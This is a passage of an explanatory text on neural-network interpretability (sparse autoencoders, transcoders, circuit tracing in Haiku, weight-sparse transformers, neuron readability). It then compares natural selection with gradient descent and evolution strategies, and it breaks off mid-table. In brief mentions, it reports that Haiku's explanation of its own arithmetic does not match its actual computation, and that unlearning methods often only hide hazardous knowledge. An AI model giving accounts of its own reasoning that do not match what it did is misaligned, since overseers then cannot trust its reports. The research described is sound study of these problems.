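In the pentagon model, five features share two numbers. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo this kind of sharing. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature strengths a, and then rebuilds x from them. In a common form,

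a = JumpReLU(W_enc x), x̂ = W_dec a,

where JumpReLU replaces every value below a threshold with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training lowers the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on active features.

Suppose an SAE with a threshold of 0.4 has learned the pentagon's five directions. If only feature 2 is active, at full strength, its own direction gives 1.00 and no other gives more than 0.31, so only feature 2 passes the threshold. Multiplying its direction by 1.00 recovers the original pair of activations. The penalty is necessary because other solutions reconstruct the activations just as well. Four units that point up, down, left and right could rebuild any pair, but would usually need two active units where the pentagon's directions need one.

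A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations perfectly and still identify the wrong features. Features 1 and 3 together produce the same activations as feature 2 at strength 0.62. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the SAE reconstructs the activations without error but outputs only feature 2, which is absent.

An SAE lists the features present at one point in the network but doesn't show how a layer computes them. A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains of features researchers must follow. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary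 transcoders gave a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version put them all in the first layer. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

### Tracing a computation

Replacing a language model's MLP outputs with a transcoder's predictions produces a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to interpret, but it copies the original imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues built one from a small 18-layer language model and a transcoder with 10 million features, and it chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They tested only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

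To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's error back in at every layer and hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had in the original model. The output then matches the original's exactly, and the features influence one another in a simple way. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is

A = a_s · w,

where a_s is the strength of s on this prompt and w is the combined weight of all direct paths from s to t. A feature with strength 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the next feature's input. If the transcoder's error adds another 0.3, the total is 1.3, and nobody can interpret the 0.3.

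In an attribution graph, the nodes are the features, tokens, errors and possible outputs, and the connections are these effects. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. The table gives the result for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from the remaining features and tokens.

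| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. A second path leads directly from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised shortcut works alongside the two-step route.

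A graph like this describes the replacement model, and the original might work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested each explanation by changing feature strengths in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a first line of verse ending in "grab it", and features for possible rhymes were active before the model had produced any of the second line, which ended in "starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" were active there, and they activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to write most of the line before anything in the network represented the rhyme, which would be possible because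 a language model produces one token at a time.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. For example, a line about moonlight that originally ended in "peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the original couplet, the same change had an effect at the line break but not at the tokens around it.

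The candidate ending also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to something that could lead to "habit". Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, and the experiments justify the word in the limited sense that the network represents a later word early and this affects the words in between. The researchers found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the transcoder missed them or the model did not plan.

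### Adding two numbers

Given "36+59=", Haiku answers 95 by combining several partial results. One group of features responds to the last digits, 6 and 9, and makes numbers that end in 5 more likely. Another responds to the approximate sizes of the two numbers and makes answers near 92 more likely. A third path has intermediate precision, and 95 is the number that fits all of them.

The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. The network needs this intermediate step because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum p(a) + q(b), with one part from each number. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to p(1) + p(2) + q(3) + q(4), and so do the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both positive, at least one of the second two must be positive. A feature that responds to both 1 + 4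 and 2 + 3 therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for the final 6 gave the answer 98, which has the same first digit as before and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing those for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Reversing the features for approximate size disrupted that path but not the last-digit path. These results support the separate paths well, although the account does not predict every answer.

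The feature for 6 and 9 also turned up in texts with no addition sign. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and the next number was its end time, minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

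When asked how it had reached 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. A model learns to produce explanations from those in its training text, and this training does not require the explanations to match the model's own computation.

Large language models may also contain the circles found in modular-addition networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, which is consistent with several Clocks working in parallel. Ameisen and colleagues regard the features they found as high- and low-precision versions of that method. Some features, such as one for sums that begin with 95, do not fit a description in terms of waves.

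### What tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the gap comes from the transcoder, whose normalised reconstruction error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, although Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features. Fixing the attention patterns causes another gap, because the graph includes the information that moves between tokens but not why it moves. When a prompt asks for the opposite of "small", the features for opposites act on the features for "large" mainly by changing the attention patterns, so the graph misses this connection.

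Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew from layer to layer. Using transcoders with more features did not help, and made the errors in the size of the effects worse.

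SAEs have a similar problem. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a language model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. People tend to overlook this because the increase in loss looks small, but when a model's loss is already low, even a small improvement takes a lot of extra training. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves and does not cover newer SAEs.

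It is also unclear whether the features are the network's own units. Haiku has no fixed number of features for a transcoder to find, since a bigger dictionary can split one feature into several. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation, but all three signalled a D on that prompt. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responded specifically to law and government in Texas, which were irrelevant to the question. Such splitting can make researchers miss that two prompts rely on the same mechanism.

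SAEs have disappointed as practical tools too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for them on downstream tasks. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems where it could measure progress.

### From activations to weights

SAEs and transcoders describe a network's activity on particular inputs. The weights are the same for every input, so a description of them could cover the whole network. Parameter decomposition aims for such a description by writing the weights as a sum of simpler parts.

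In the pentagon model, the matrix W has five columns, one for each feature's direction. It is the sum of five matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero. If only feature 2 is active, four of these matrices output zero, so removing them leaves the two hidden values unchanged. Someone who did not know the features could look for such a split by requiring that the parts add up to W and that each input needs as few of them as possible. The parts must also be simple, because otherwise the whole network could count as a single part, which would meet the first requirement without explaining anything.

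Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced a stochastic version (SPD) later that year. APD looks for the shortest description of a network's mechanisms. This resembles the codes for whole networks, but the description should consist of meaningful parts. SPD scales down the parts that an input supposedly doesn't need by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. Because the parts must add up to the real weights, the decomposition is less likely than a transcoder to contain a component that the original network lacks.

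No such decomposition yet exists for a large language model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) treats finding a readable way to divide the weights of ordinary models as an unsolved problem, and instead studies transformers trained to have very few connections.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the training procedure to make the resulting networks easier to interpret. They trained GPT-2-style transformers at OpenAI on Python code, with the usual cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimiser. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. The zeroed weights still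 received gradients, so a connection could return if it became useful.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They fixed all units outside the circuit at their average activation and required a task loss of at most 0.15, equivalent to always giving the right continuation a probability of 86%. When sparse models and normally trained, or dense, models had equal loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

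The clearest circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive output for a double mark and a negative output for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines the next token.

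A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If this description is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues tested long lists and found that the full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability whose circuits nobody had traced.

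Other circuits were messier. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217. They chose the circuits they interpreted because they seemed simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things.

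Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of parameters fixed, removing more connections made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues could not get far beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

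Researchers also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the two models to correspond at every layer, using small networks to translate between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary and come from four-layer models.

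### Is the opacity necessary?

The sparse transformers are good evidence that some of the opacity comes from how people normally train networks. Adding one constraint, while keeping the same kind of data, the same loss and nearly the same optimiser, produced circuits that a person can follow. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

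But sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and the ordinary training loss does not reward sparsity. If dense networks achieve more with the same resources partly because each weight serves several purposes, then training for performance naturally produces tangled circuits. Gao and colleagues say that better methods could considerably reduce the computation sparse training needs. They add that a little superposition may always be an advantage, so even an efficient method might leave some of it in place.

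In late 2026 several researchers challenged the assumption behind this trade-off by arguing that the neurons of dense networks are already readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, an image network that had supplied the best-known examples of neurons with unrelated jobs. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He added architectural improvements that have since become common, kept the model's size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were now easy to interpret. He attributes the confusing neurons to a flawed design and weak tools, not to superposition.

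For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. He argues that many jobs that look unrelated have a common origin. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

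Cammarata describes his essay as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how strong an activation has to be to count and on what counts as one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who, like Cammarata, work at the company Goodfire, report firmer numbers in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement can repair.

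These results weaken the case that neurons are hopelessly tangled, but they do not fully explain the model. Random text is an easy comparison, since a neuron for Colorado is irrelevant to most passages. Bushnaq's point about SAEs also applies to the 2.9%, because a small rise in loss can undo a large amount of training. Even knowing what every neuron does would not explain how thousands of them together produce an answer. The findings also conflict with earlier tests by Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who found transcoder features clearly better than strongly active neurons on all their measures, though they used different models and tools. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the results hold for architectures that those laboratories keep private.

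Neurons are useful for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but changing their activity steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons to test "unlearning" methods, which are meant to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most of them appeared only to hide it.

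### Undiscovered parts or no short description

The optimistic view is that language models have parts that people can understand and that researchers are still learning how to find them. The best evidence for it comes from predictions that could have failed but proved correct. Swapping two groups of features changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, and researchers used a diagram of a sparse circuit to predict a mistake that dense models also make. The tools are new, and the share of neurons that appear readable has risen sharply since 2023 as methods have improved. On this view, tracing could explain only a quarter of prompts in 2025 because that one method is limited.

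The pessimistic view is based on the same experiments. Lindsey and colleagues write that faithful descriptions seem to need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for simple prompts, and that almost every prompt they examined involved several mechanisms working in parallel. Gao and colleagues say that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". The lengths of the codes for whole networks also support this view. At one bit per parameter, a code for a model with a billion parameters takes a billion bits, about as much information as 2,000 books of English text. That figure is an upper limit, but nobody has found a code nearly short enough for a person to read.

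A long description can still be readable. A telephone directory has no short description, yet anyone can look up a number in it. Much of what a language model learns consists of separate facts and associations, and the optimists may be right about these even if the complete account would be very long. Behaviour is harder to read when it depends on thousands of small effects at once and no part can be understood without the others. The acronym example gives some idea of this. Pruning its graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered the graph's completeness from 0.87 to 0.58, so a large part of the computation ran through nodes that each contributed little. Nobody has measured how much of a large model's behaviour depends on many small effects in this way.

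Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely by splitting them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has given that goal a lower priority and shifted towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons include recent misbehaviour by AI systems that needs investigating, and newer models that solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. These reasons concern urgency and do not imply that a complete account is impossible. Investigators who want to know why a model took a particular action often need only the part of the computation that led to it.

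## When natural selection follows a gradient

Under certain conditions, natural selection moves a population's average traits in a direction set partly by the slope of fitness, though it doesn't compute that slope. Biologists have had a formula for this since the 1970s, and recent papers draw a parallel between this process and the training of neural networks.

### Variation times slope

Suppose three types of an asexual insect are equally common, with wings of 9, 10 and 11 millimetres, and offspring have exactly their parent's wing length. If the types leave 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 offspring per insect, the average wing length in the next generation is

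(9 × 0.9 + 10 × 1.0 + 11 × 1.1) / 3 = 10.067.

The increase of 0.067 equals the variance of wing length (the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.667) multiplied by the slope of fitness (0.1 per millimetre). With wings of 8, 10 and 12 millimetres and the same slope, both the variance and the increase would be four times as large.

Lande's equation, which Russell Lande published in its general form in 1979, extends this to several traits:

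Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄.

Here Δz̄ is the change in the average traits over one generation, W̄ is the population's average fitness, and ∇ln W̄ contains the slope of ln W̄ with respect to each trait. The matrix G describes the heritable variation in the traits. Its diagonal entries are variances, and its other entries are covariances, which measure how much two traits vary together. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, describes the equation as central to the theory of how several traits evolve together, and notes that it holds only under simplifying conditions.

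*Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space* applies this kind of model to bacteria under selection for faster migration, which depends on both swimming speed and growth rate. The two traits appeared to trade off. The table uses illustrative values, with a variance of 1 for each trait and a covariance of −0.8, to show how the traits change in one generation when speed matters more for fitness and when growth rate does.

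| Slope for speed | Slope for growth | Change in speed | Change in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.22 | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.14 | 0.22 |

In the top row, growth slows although faster growth would raise fitness. Selection on growth itself contributes 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, but selection on speed contributes −0.8 × 0.3 = −0.24, because fast swimmers leave more offspring and tend to grow slowly. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* calls these the direct and indirect components of the response. Together they move the population in a direction 51° away from steepest ascent. Average fitness still rises, but only about half as fast as it would without the covariance.

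The population has nine times as much variation along the trade-off (faster swimming with slower growth, or the reverse) as in the direction that improves both traits, so most of the change follows the trade-off. *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass* explains that biologists call the direction with the most heritable variation the line of least evolutionary resistance.

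The real bacteria did evolve in different directions in rich and minimal growth medium. But the researchers did not measure G directly, and they inferred the negative correlation partly from the evolved changes, so the experiment is not an independent test of the equation. Predictions for wild populations often fail. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, traits under selection frequently stay the same or change in the wrong direction because they are correlated with traits that nobody measured.

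### Heritable variation as a preconditioner

Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, before they take a step:

w ← w − ηP∇L.

Lande's equation has the same form, with G in place of ηP and a plus sign because selection increases fitness, while gradient descent reduces loss. If all traits had the same variance and no covariance, it would be plain gradient ascent, with the variance as the learning rate. Unlike Adam's preconditioner, which rescales each parameter separately, G can also include covariances between traits, so selection on one trait can change another.

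A preconditioner can also change where the process ends. In the earlier model with output w₁ + 2w₂ and target 5, gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (1, 2), the shortest solution. With the bacterial G as a fixed preconditioner, every step is a multiple of (−0.6, 1.2) instead of (1, 2), and the process reaches (−1.67, 3.33), which fits the target equally well. When many genotypes are equally fit, the variation in a population can therefore help determine which of them evolves, much as an optimiser's design affects which solution training finds.

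Engineers choose P, whereas G results from mutation, past selection and chance, and it changes over time. G also allows very little movement in most directions. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) reports that measured genetic variation often amounts to about a hundred effective directions, in genomes of around a billion letters. Unlike gradient descent, selection can't move a population in a direction in which its members don't differ.

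### Random mutations that descend on average

Even a single network can follow the gradient through random mutation. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a procedure that adds to every weight an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the loss does not rise, the program keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔL, the program keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL) and otherwise restores the old weights. A larger β makes the selection stricter.

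The proof compares each mutation with its mirror image, which changes every weight by the same amount in the opposite direction. Both are equally likely. If the mutations are tiny, the loss is almost a straight slope over that distance, so when one of the pair raises the loss by d, the other lowers it by d. The program always keeps the improvement and keeps the harmful change with probability of about 1 − βd. The two movements therefore nearly cancel, leaving a small average movement downhill. Averaged over all possible mutations, the sideways parts cancel as well, and what remains is

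−(βσ²/2) ∇L

per trial. This is a gradient descent step with learning rate βσ²/2.

Suppose one weight has a slope of 2, mutations are exactly +0.001 or −0.001, and β = 10. The program always keeps helpful mutations and keeps harmful ones with probability 0.980. The average movement is −0.0000099, close to the formula's −0.00001. Each accepted mutation is about a hundred times as large as this average, so a single run looks mostly like a random walk.

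Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on networks that had to reproduce a sine wave. Their first test used a network with 90 parameters and kept only mutations that did not raise the loss. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, except for some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same weights as gradient descent. With β = 1,000 and a wider shallow network, single runs looked little like the gradient path, but their average again approached it. When the mutations were too large, the networks no longer followed the gradient path. Some could still learn by a different path, but even larger mutations prevented learning altogether.

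The average path of many runs may not match any individual run. For example, the two-parameter network with output abx and target 2 has a saddle at a = b = 0, and gradient descent starting there would never move. Random mutations soon push a run off the saddle, and it is equally likely to reach a solution where a and b are both positive or one where both are negative. The average over many runs therefore stays at the saddle, exactly as gradient descent does, even though nearly every run has found a good solution.

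The randomness also matters after a run has fitted the data. In the model w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, mutations along the line of solutions do not change the loss, so selection doesn't filter them out. With σ = 0.01 and β = 100, a run from (0, 0) gets close to the line within about a thousand trials. After 10,000 trials, it has typically drifted about one unit along the line, away from the shortest solution. Whitelam and colleagues infer that networks trained in the two ways will generalise equally well. That follows only while the weights stay close together, which lasts longer when mutations are smaller, and not for long runs with many equally good solutions.

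### The cost of undirected mutation

If the program keeps only mutations that do not raise the loss, it moves down the gradient by an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per trial. This is because the component of a mutation along the gradient has standard deviation σ, and the program keeps only the downhill half. The distance does not depend on how steep the slope is.

The whole mutation is much longer, because it changes all N weights. Its typical length is σ√N, so the average progress is a fraction 1/√(2πN) of that length. This fraction is about 1/217 for the network with 7,489 parameters and about 1/80,000 for a network with a billion. A gradient step of the same length would point entirely downhill.

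Larger mutations do not remove this inefficiency, because the loss curves upward and moving too far sideways raises it. In a bowl that curves equally in every direction, even with the best choice of σ, one trial lowers the loss by only about 0.4/N as much as one well-chosen gradient step. With a billion weights, matching that step would take about 2.5 billion trials, although computing a gradient takes only about as much work as a few trials. Running trials in parallel saves time but does not reduce the number needed. Fewer trials are needed when the loss is nearly flat in most directions, because sideways movement then raises it only a little. This may help explain why evolution strategies can train language models at all.

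### What an equivalence requires

The match with gradient descent does not depend on the particular rule in Whitelam and colleagues' procedure. A parent could instead have two mutated offspring, one of which becomes the next parent. The average step then points up the fitness gradient if the following conditions hold:

- Fitness depends only on the genotype, and the relation never changes.
- The genotype is a list of continuous numbers whose length is fixed.
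- Mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction.
- The fitter of the two offspring is more likely to survive, and the chance depends only on the difference in fitness.
- Offspring inherit from one parent only.

Natural selection can also follow a gradient in a large, interbreeding population if genes mix throughout it, so that each tiny mutation eventually spreads to everyone or disappears. This condition rules out the formation of separate species.

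Under these conditions, natural selection follows the gradient on average, but it need not match SGD in other ways. The length of its step need not be proportional to the slope, because the chance of survival can respond to fitness differences in many ways. Its noise comes from mutations, whereas SGD's comes from the choice of training examples, and one example can change many weights together. In the model w₁ + 2w₂ with the single input (1, 2), every SGD step changes w₂ by exactly twice as much as w₁, while mutations change the two weights independently. The equivalence therefore supports only arguments that depend on the average direction, not those about speed or the choice among equally good solutions.

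### Optimisers and geometry from evolutionary equations

Two papers from 2026 start from population genetics and allow more complicated variation. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule and their "temperature" from physics. His model multiplies the number of individuals with each genotype by that genotype's fitness, then spreads their offspring by random mutation. He follows one lineage whose genotypes form a narrow bell curve. The lineage's average genotype moves by the variance of its genotypes times the slope of log fitness, as in Lande's equation.

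A lineage that starts with one individual has no variation, so selection can't move it at first. Mutation adds the same variance every generation, and the learning rate grows with it. To keep the lineage narrow enough for the equations to work, Grimmer repeatedly picks a random part of it and follows only that part. Each part has its own average, so this choice adds noise, which plays the role of genetic drift. In the simplest form, the variance of the noise must be

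W = μ²I − (V_next − V),

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds to each number in the genotype, I is the identity matrix, and V and V_next are the lineage's variances before and after the step. If mutation adds 1 unit and V stays at 5, the noise variance is 1. Shrinking V from 5 to 4 raises it to 2, because narrower parts have more widely scattered averages.

V can have almost any shape as long as the noise follows this rule. With different choices of V, Grimmer obtains SGD, many preconditioned methods, and a damped version of Newton's method, which scales the step according to the curvature. Suppose a lineage has variance 1 and its average genotype is one unit from a fitness peak with curvature 3. Multiplying the variance by the slope at the average genotype would move the average three units, far past the peak. The damped step is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75, and selection would move a bell-shaped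 population the same distance. Lande's equation also gives 0.75, because it uses the slope of the population's average fitness instead of the slope of fitness at the average genotype.

Adam fails Grimmer's test because its momentum can keep moving the weights when the current gradient is zero, whereas selection has no effect when there are no differences in fitness. Grimmer's modified version of Adam uses past gradients only to amplify the response to the current one, and it still solved a standard two-dimensional test problem with a narrow, curved ridge.

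These derivations do not show that real populations use such optimisers. The person running the simulation decides which part of the population to follow, and Grimmer says there is no reason to expect a population's variation to evolve towards a preferred preconditioner by itself. Recovering the whole population would require simulating many lineages and weighting each by its accumulated fitness. The proof also assumes asexual reproduction and fitness that does not depend on how common other genotypes are.

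Vanchurin instead changes how distance is measured. If the unit of distance in each direction is proportional to the population's spread in that direction, Lande's equation becomes steepest ascent, and the 51° turn in the bacterial example disappears. *Adaptive landscapes, genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* had already combined fitness landscapes with a measure of genetic distance to study selection and drift. Vanchurin adds a comparison with learning algorithms, in which evolution resembles SGD, Adam or natural gradient descent (which adapts its steps to the statistics of the gradients), depending on how this geometry relates to the random fluctuations in evolutionary change. Nobody has measured those fluctuations directly, so we don't know which algorithm, if any, describes evolution best.

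### Where the likeness breaks down

Selection on large mutations depends on fitness some distance away, not only on the local slope. Gradient descent with small steps can't cross between the two-parameter network's two branches of solutions, but one large mutation could. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) derives limits on the variation and step size in evolutionary algorithms, beyond which a population's average can jump across the valley between two fitness peaks. Overly large mutations can also make progress negative.

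Lande's equation allows for recombination, and biologists use it mainly for sexual populations. But recombination can separate genes that work only together. In the same network, the parents (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both have zero loss, while a child that takes a from one and b from the other, such as (1, −2), has a loss of 8. Gradient descent never mixes two solutions this way.

In a finite population, chance also changes a trait's average. If the trait has variance 1 and 100 individuals reproduce, random sampling shifts the average by about 0.1 per generation, while a fitness slope of 0.01 shifts it by 0.01. Random shifts partly cancel and selection accumulates, so the two effects become equal after about 100 generations. With weaker slopes or smaller populations, the gradient predicts little of the short-term change.

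Whether natural selection resembles gradient descent in a changing environment depends on how the environment changes. If conditions vary at random around a stable pattern, each generation resembles a mini-batch, and Grimmer shows that a lineage climbs the average slope of log fitness. The logarithm matters because growth multiplies across generations. A type that leaves 2 offspring in good years and 0.4 in bad ones averages 1.2, but over one year of each it shrinks to 0.8 of its original number. If the pattern itself keeps changing, selection has no fixed landscape to climb, unlike training on a fixed dataset.

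A more basic difficulty is that an organism's fitness can depend on other organisms. Suppose type A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. The population can cycle through the three types forever. No fixed fitness function could rise at every stage, because it must return to its starting value when the population returns to its starting state. In machine learning, systems that train against copies of themselves are a closer parallel to this than ordinary gradient descent is.

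### Is gradient descent a selection process?

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. He defines it by three conditions: a system's features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each new state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. He counts SGD as an example because mini-batches make the weights vary, poor settings of the weights have large gradients and so change quickly, and small steps keep successive settings similar.

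His model of a combination lock illustrates how gradient descent and natural selection both build on partial success. The lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each. Guess and Check, trying one random combination per second, would take about 10²⁵ years to find the right one. If each wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter, the search takes only about ten minutes, even one wheel at a time.

Arthur considers the objection that variation in SGD is not purely random because the gradient directs it. He replies that selective breeding is also directed and still meets the usual conditions for selection. But a breeder chooses among animals that already differ, whereas a gradient descent step produces no alternatives to choose from. His second condition is also a poor guide to quality, because the weights can stay indefinitely at the saddle of the two-parameter network, where the loss is high.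 Arthur says he included neural networks mainly to stimulate ideas.

The biologist Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for natural selection, which Arthur generalises, are that individuals differ, their differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in fitness. An ordinary training run has no such individuals, so it is not natural selection in that sense. The equivalence proofs show that choosing among random variants can produce the same average movement as a gradient, but not that every process that follows a gradient chooses among variants.

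## Training the same networks by evolution and by gradient descent

Evolution strategies train a network by trying random changes to its weights and moving towards the changes that score well, without computing gradients. Since 2025, researchers have applied them to language models with billions of parameters, a scale that for years few people thought such methods could handle. Researchers can now compare evolution and gradient descent on the same networks. If the changes are tiny and there are enough altered copies of the network, the average step is a gradient step, as it is for natural selection with small mutations. Any difference in the results must therefore come from noise, larger changes or the way people set up the search.

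### The update

At each step, the program makes N copies of the network, adds different random noise to each copy's weights and scores every copy. It then moves the original weights θ by an average of the noise, weighted by the scores:

θ ← θ + (α / Nσ) Σ Rₙεₙ.

Here εₙ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The number σ sets the size of the changes, Rₙ is the score of the copy with weights θ + σεₙ, and α is the learning rate. Unlike natural selection, this method keeps none of the copies after using their scores. A copy that scores below average moves θ in the direction opposite to its εₙ.

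The two-parameter network with output abx and target 2 is small enough to work through by hand. It starts at a = 1 and b = 0.5, as in the first worked example, and σ is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, each weight in the four copies is moved up or down by exactly 0.1 instead of by a random amount. The score is the negative of the loss.

| Change in a | Change in b | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
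| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.66 | −0.898 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.44 | −1.217 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.54 | −1.066 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.36 | −1.345 |

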